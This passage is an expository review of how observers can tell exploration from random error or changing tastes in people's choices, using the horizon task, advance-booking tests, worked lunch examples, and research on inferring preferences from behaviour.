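| | Random error | Changing taste | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching over time | Constant | Constant, with runs | Usually declines |
| After a bad lunch at B | No effect | No effect | She is less likely to return soon |
| When few lunches remain | No effect | No effect | She is less likely to try a little-known café |

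All three rows have exceptions. People who become more careful with practice make fewer errors, so their switching also declines. If someone tires of whatever she ate yesterday, her tastes depend on her past choices. An epsilon-greedy learner with a fixed ε never stops switching, and one who follows explore-then-commit doesn't react to bad lunches until her trial period ends.

Random errors and changes in taste are unlikely to depend on the number of lunches left, so choices that do depend on it are good evidence of exploration. Finding no such effect is weaker evidence against exploration, because a learner who follows win-stay-lose-shift or Thompson sampling doesn't consider how much time remains.

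### The horizon task

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) tested how people respond to the number of choices they have left. In its "horizon task", people play many short games with two slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, with its own average and a standard deviation of 8.

The experimenters dictate the first four plays of each game. In some games people play one machine once and the other three times, and in others they play each machine twice. They then get either one free choice or six. The analysis uses only the first free choice, when people in short and long games have had the same kind of experience and differ only in how many choices they have left.

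The researchers summarise these choices with a version of Boltzmann choice:

P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward difference + bonus × information difference + side bias) ÷ (√2 × noise)))

The reward difference is the left machine's average reward so far minus the right's. The information difference is 1 if the person knows less about the left machine, −1 if they know less about the right, and 0 if they have played both equally often. The bonus measures, in points, how much the person favours the less familiar machine.

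Suppose the left machine has paid 4 points less on average than the right one, but the person has played it only once. With no side bias, a bonus of 0 and noise of 5, they choose it 36% of the time. If a longer game raises the bonus to 5 and the noise to 10, they choose it 52% of the time. An observer who ignored the length of the game would think the person liked the left machine better.

People do change in both of these ways. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that among 46 people, both the bonus and the noise were higher in long games (p < 0.001 for each). The games with one free choice serve as a baseline that accounts for people's differing attitudes to the unknown and their ordinary inconsistency, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*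 (2017) explains.

People choose the apparently worse machine more often when they could use what they learn, and it is hard to tell whether this extra noise is exploration or error. They may be choosing at random in order to learn. But Wang and Wilson (2026) point out in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* that long games are also harder to think through, so people might miscalculate more.

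### How random is the noise?

Wang and Wilson also asked whether the noise is random. They had 65 people play each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them that the games repeated. If someone picks the machine with the lower average 30% of the time purely at random, their two choices will differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the repeated games. If something about the game itself determines those choices, the two will always match.

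People fell in between, with at least 14% of the variability (uncertainty range 5% to 29%) coming from features of the games that the model left out. The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes anything else that differed between the two plays, such as where the person was looking. In simulations, the method also underestimated the repeatable part of the noise by about a third.

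Even when the noise rises, an observer can't tell why from choices alone. In the model that Feng and colleagues use, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. Giving the reward half as much weight or halving the threshold has the same effect on choices as doubling the noise. Response times can distinguish a lower threshold from a weaker signal relative to the noise, and they indicate that the weaker signal accounts for most of the change in long games. An observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake this change for a weaker preference between the machines.

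The preference for unfamiliar machines and the noise seem to come from separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017) reports that stimulating this part of the brain affected people's information seeking but not the randomness of their choices.

### Why everyday records rarely allow this test

The four dictated plays matter because people who choose freely return to what they like. A café that a newcomer has visited only once is often one that disappointed her, so her record doesn't separate knowing little about a café from disliking it.

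The experimenters also decide how long each game lasts, whereas in ordinary life, people who are about to leave town differ from residents in other ways. A tourist may try a new restaurant every night because she enjoys variety. An unexpected change in the length of someone's stay would be better evidence. If an employer extends a newcomer's one-month posting to six months and she then starts trying unfamiliar cafés, she is probably exploring, unless the extension also changed her budget or her mood.

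An observer can instead remove the reason to explore by telling people what they would have got from the option they didn't choose, as Rich and Gureckis did with one group of beekeepers. But an app can't show someone how much she would have enjoyed a lunch she didn't eat.

A personality test is unlikely to help an observer tell learning apart from noise or changing tastes. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) reports that people's exploration in bandit tasks is not linked to personality or psychiatric assessments.

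### A test using advance bookings

Economists often attribute apparent randomness in people's choices to information the observer lacks. Rawat and Rust explain that someone who always takes the best action can seem to choose at random if the observer sees only part of what that person sees.

In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study a person whose utility may change every day in ways only she can see. They ask what distinguishes someone who is gradually learning her own fixed taste.

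Suppose the woman must book today's and tomorrow's lunches now. She can book A for both days, B for both days, or A today and B tomorrow. A learner in this model never books A and then B. If she expects A to be worth 6 and B to be worth 5, tomorrow's news may raise her estimate for A to 9 or lower it to 3, but she expects that estimate to average 6. If she expected the news to make B look better than A on average, she would already prefer B.

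A person with changing tastes might well book A for today and B for tomorrow. Suppose she prefers A by 2 today, has an even chance of keeping this taste tomorrow, and will otherwise prefer B by 3. A's expected advantage tomorrow is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so she books B for tomorrow.

Frick and colleagues prove that a person who plans ahead correctly behaves like someone learning about a fixed taste if and only if she never makes such mixed bookings. The rule applies to every pair of options whenever both unmixed bookings are available. It can't detect tastes that drift in no predictable direction, because they also give her no reason to expect a change of mind. A learner could also break the rule with a single careless booking.

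People who learn by exploring are a bigger problem for the test. In the main version of the model, the woman gets the same news whatever she chooses. A newcomer who can learn about a café only by eating there might book A and then B to try both, and the test would wrongly indicate that her tastes were changing. Frick and colleagues note that their model can be extended to cover this kind of learning.

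Without advance bookings, the corresponding condition is weaker. If some people choose A when B is available, and the next day they choose between only A and B, at least some of them must choose A again. If new evidence had led all of them to prefer B, their average estimate the day before would already have favoured B.

This holds only when the second choice is between two options. Suppose soup is worth 6 to a diner. She knows that either meat or fish is worth 10 to her and the other 0, but she doesn't know which. She orders soup, because meat and fish are each worth 5 on average. Once she learns which one she likes, she never orders soup from the full menu again. People who choose with random errors also satisfy the condition, because they sometimes repeat a choice. Violating the condition can therefore count against learning, but satisfying it can't establish that someone is learning.

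### When the wrong kind of noise fits perfectly

An observer can also go wrong by assuming the right amount of randomness in the wrong place. Suppose people can eat a sandwich now, or wait an hour and then choose between a sandwich and soup. The observer wants to estimate the discount factor, which is how much a lunch in an hour counts compared with one now. Of these people, 35% eat now, and those who wait split evenly between sandwich and soup.

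If the values of the two lunches are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the better lunch is worth 0.56 on average. If only the lunches vary in value, the 35% who eat now imply a discount factor of 0.68. Many economic models also add a random amount to the value of waiting itself, and under such a model the same choices imply a discount factor of 0.97.

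Both models fit the choices exactly, so a longer record would not show which is right. Frick and colleagues prove that, if only the lunches vary, the model with the extra noise overestimates the discount factor when most people wait and underestimates it when most don't. The proof covers any noise with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

### Behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a decision rule that turns rewards into behaviour. If any decision rule is allowed, every reward function can fit every possible record of behaviour.

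The woman who ate at A, B and A may have liked each choice and chosen perfectly. She may have disliked each one and always chosen the worst option, or she may not care about lunch and follow a fixed timetable. All three accounts can fit every lunch she will ever eat. In the same way, an observer can redescribe any learner as someone who always chooses perfectly but whose tastes change from day to day.

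Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the decision rule. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the odd accounts adds only a few lines to that second program, such as "she likes whatever she does", so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true account, with its separate tastes, beliefs and biases, is probably longer.

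The trade-off between belief and desire in the food-truck example is a milder case of the same problem. The horizon task avoids it because the experimenters assume that people want points. Without that assumption, a person who chose the less familiar machine more often in long games might just like unfamiliar machines in long games.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

One remedy is to assume part of the decision rule and infer the rest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. They tested their method on recordings of people playing a street-crossing game and a driving game. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the crossing game and 72% in the driving game, compared with 55% and 63% for a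 standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. This improvement is better evidence for the assumption about foresight than for the inferred rewards.

If the assumption is right, even a bias can help reveal what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational walker moves away from a dangerous hole no matter which of two prizes is larger. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which prize is larger.

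Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to infer what people believed about their actions, and an observer can try to learn the whole decision rule in the same way. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans. This sometimes led to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and replacing an exact planner with it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They conclude that observers need a compromise between learning the rule from data and building in what researchers already know about human biases.

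For a learner, this remedy also requires the same rule to apply across tasks, but someone may explore boldly when choosing between slot machines and cautiously when choosing a doctor.

The observer could ask the woman why she went to B. She might not yet know whether she likes its food, but she can probably say whether she was trying it out, wanted a change or took a wrong turn. Her answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret, which means assuming that she understands her own reasons and reports them honestly. That assumption is often more plausible than a detailed one about how she updates her estimates.

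### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of learner

An observer who decides that someone is learning still has to choose a model of how. Chan and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong choice by pairing each of their trained machines with every kind of demonstrator, not only the kind it was trained for. The table shows how many points each learner gained or lost over 50 rounds compared with having no help:

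| How the learner chose | Machine trained for that learner | Trained for epsilon-greedy | Trained for the Gittins rule | Trained for a noisy optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

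A wrong model of learning was usually better than assuming no learning. The full results include 20 pairings of a learner with a machine trained for a different kind of learner. In 16 of them, the learner did better than with the machine trained for a noisy optimizer.

The machine trained for an epsilon-greedy learner helped all four learners that had room to improve, with gains of 0.33 to 2.13 points. Only the Gittins learner, which already chose almost as well as possible, did worse with it. The machine trained for the Gittins learner hurt everyone except the upper credible limit learner, and a real noisy optimizer did 3.09 points worse with it.

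A model of one type of learner may work for another type, even if the reverse is not true. Treating a Thompson sampler as epsilon-greedy still gained 0.33 points, but treating an epsilon-greedy learner as a Thompson sampler lost 2.18. The epsilon-greedy learner benefited only from the machine trained for it. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out which learning strategies people actually use.
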